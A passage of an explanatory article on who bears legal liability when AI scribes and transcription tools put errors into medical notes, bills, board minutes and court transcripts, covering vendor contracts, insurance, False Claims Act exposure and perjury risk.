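A patient also has to identify a standard that the vendor failed to meet. In *Lowe*, experts relied on published guidance on making record software easy to use safely. APhA's *Court rejects liability of health information technology firm for alleged antibiotic overdose* describes a patient who could not identify such a standard. The court dismissed the claim, reasoning that a company able to add safeguards did not necessarily have a duty to add them. In the hydralazine case, the correct prescription was already in the patient's record. An expert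 could testify that the software should have compared that prescription with the draft and flagged the difference. TMLT advises practices to use prompts that make doctors confirm drugs, doses and allergies, which is some evidence that such a safeguard is practical.

Device regulation does not yet set a standard for AI scribes. The Food and Drug Administration oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and in November 2026 it was still considering whether AI devices need a new framework, according to Bettelheim. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that 27 scribes were in use in England and none was regulated as a medical device. Neither a patient nor a vendor can therefore cite a regulator's test of the scribe. Passing such a test might not be enough to protect a vendor, since Cerner's software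 had a government safety certification.

False advertising claims are another way to hold a vendor responsible. Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts hospital notes and summaries, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that its accuracy claims were deceptive, and the two sides settled in September 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate applied to each summary, about 54 would have contained a severe hallucination. Pieces paid nothing but accepted stricter rules for its marketing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

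### What a contract can shift

Vendors use contracts to limit what they owe. In a disclaimer, the vendor declines to promise accurate output. A liability cap sets the most it will pay, and an indemnity requires one side to reimburse the other for certain claims. Shryock reports that scribe contracts typically limit the vendor's liability for documentation errors.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court considered a license under which a clinic using HeartWise's screening software "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The clinic had told a 29-year-old man that his results were normal, and he died of a congenital heart condition weeks later. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case as an example of a contract protecting a developer, because the court held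 that HeartWise had no duty to interpret scans or make diagnoses.

This ruling may protect a scribe vendor less than it protected HeartWise. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its program's rules, but the family had not alleged mistakes in either. A scribe vendor's job is to turn speech into an accurate note, so a wrong drug name falls within the work it agreed to do. The clause also did not prevent a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising, which the court revived.

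A liability cap in the hospital's contract with the vendor can affect which company ends up paying, but it generally does not limit what the patient can claim, because she did not sign the contract. Suppose a jury awards her $2 million and holds the vendor 30% responsible, or $600,000. If state law lets her collect everything from the hospital, the hospital could ask the vendor for that $600,000. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital may have to absorb the other $400,000. If the hospital also agreed to indemnify the vendor, it could have to cover the vendor's $200,000 as well.

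MICA advises practices to have a lawyer review these contracts, and to negotiate out risky terms or choose another vendor. It also suggests asking whether the practice can get stored recordings to defend a lawsuit, and whether the vendor keeps them until the deadline for suing has passed. Keeping them that long would preserve the best evidence for either side, but it conflicts with the privacy reasons for deleting audio early.

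### No publicly known malpractice cases yet

Healthcare Dive reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026, and no named case appears to have surfaced by early December. The lawsuits against Sharp HealthCare and other health systems are about recording, not injuries from wrong notes.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that the notes are safe. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Healthcare Dive that it "doesn't mean there are zero", because malpractice suits take a long time to move through the courts. Many doctors began using scribes only in 2025 or 2026. Some claims also settle privately, and a patient may never learn that software drafted the note. Unutzer considers the risk in any individual case low, since the software has to make a serious error, the doctor has to miss it and the patient has to be harmed by it. Across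 millions of visits, this will still happen sometimes.

A wrong note can also be expensive without causing an injury. MICA says that some cases involving good medical care settle because the documentation is poor. If the note describes an examination that never happened, jurors may doubt the doctor's account of everything else.

### What insurers advise and cover

TMLT recommends setting aside time each day to review drafts, avoiding automatic signatures and documenting staff training. MICA wants practices to prohibit clinicians from using their own AI software on personal phones during visits. Some doctors add a disclaimer that software may have introduced errors. *Virtual Scribing*, which Lembitz wrote for the malpractice insurer COPIC, says that such disclaimers "offer no real protection" and may increase liability. A doctor who warns of errors instead of correcting them has admitted knowing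 about the risk.

Neither TMLT's nor MICA's guidance announces higher premiums or reduced malpractice cover for doctors who use AI scribes, and as of early December 2026 no insurer appears to have published such a change. Other kinds of business insurance are changing faster. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional services. *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a similar gap in digital health.

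These exclusions could hurt a hospital even if its own malpractice policy is unchanged. If a vendor has promised to reimburse the hospital but the vendor's insurance excludes AI errors, the vendor can pay only with the cash it has. A hospital can ask for proof of the vendor's cover before signing a contract and each time the policy renews.

### Wrong billing codes

A note also supports the bill for the visit, so an error in it can make the bill wrong. Some scribes recommend billing codes as well. Since 2021, doctors have generally chosen the code for an office visit by the complexity of their decisions or the time they spent, not by how many body parts they examined. An invented illness may therefore add a lot to the bill, even though an invented knee examination may add nothing. Errors like the false diabetes entry in the Davis pilot are worrying because Medicare pays private health plans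 more for members with diabetes.

The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly submit false claims to the federal government or cause others to submit them. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake, so a doctor who reviewed the draft and missed an error has a reasonable defense. It would be harder to defend a doctor who signed hundreds of notes within seconds of opening them, and the government could use the audit log as evidence of recklessness.

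The penalties can be far larger than the overpayment. If a practice overcharged Medicare by $40 on each of 100 visits, the loss would be $4,000, and triple damages would come to $12,000. The Act also imposes a penalty for each false claim, at least $14,000 in 2025, so the total could exceed $1.4 million. Even if the practice was not reckless, it generally has to return an overpayment it discovers, and knowingly keeping the money can create liability under the Act.

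UTHealth Houston lists warning signs that auditors may find in the data, including notes with identical structures, rapid sign-off, and codes that don't match how sick the patients were. These signs justify a closer look but don't prove fraud, since an AI scribe gives honest notes the same structure too. No audit or enforcement figures specific to AI-drafted notes appear to be public as of early December 2026.

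Vendors can also be liable under the Act. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells medical-record software, agreed to pay $155 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its product, causing customers to submit false claims. Researchers at MedStar Health later studied settlements over electronic records and called for more openness from vendors. A scribe vendor whose software systematically suggested codes that were too high could face a similar accusation.

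### False minutes and faulty transcripts

Careless minutes are less likely to cost directors their own money. Suppose the AI summary of the Harlow Logistics meeting became the minutes, and executives went ahead with the purchase without the modeling the board had demanded. The acquiring company would bear the loss, and either it or shareholders acting on its behalf would have to sue. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. A director who skimmed the draft might therefore pay nothing, but the protection would not cover one who knowingly approved a false account.

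The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King warned in January 2026 that even minor inaccuracies in minutes can expose an organization to investigations and lawsuits. A secretary who fails to check an AI draft may have to answer to the employer, but the directors who approve the minutes can't pass their own duties to the secretary or the software.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993) that court reporters don't share a judge's absolute immunity from damages. The case arose after a convicted man's appeal was delayed for years by a late transcript. The Court reasoned that a reporter's job is to record what people say, not to exercise discretion as a judge does. A person suing over a wrong word would still have to prove that the error caused a loss, which is difficult if the court can correct the transcript from the audio or if the appeal would have failed anyway.

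In California, a transcriber who certifies a machine draft without checking it may face a more direct risk, because the certificate is a declaration under penalty of perjury. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats a person who states something without qualification, not knowing it to be true, like a person who states something they know is false. Prosecutors would still have to prove the other elements of perjury, including willfulness. But a transcriber who certified a transcript as "full, true and correct" without playing the recording could not safely rely on the defense that they believed the software.
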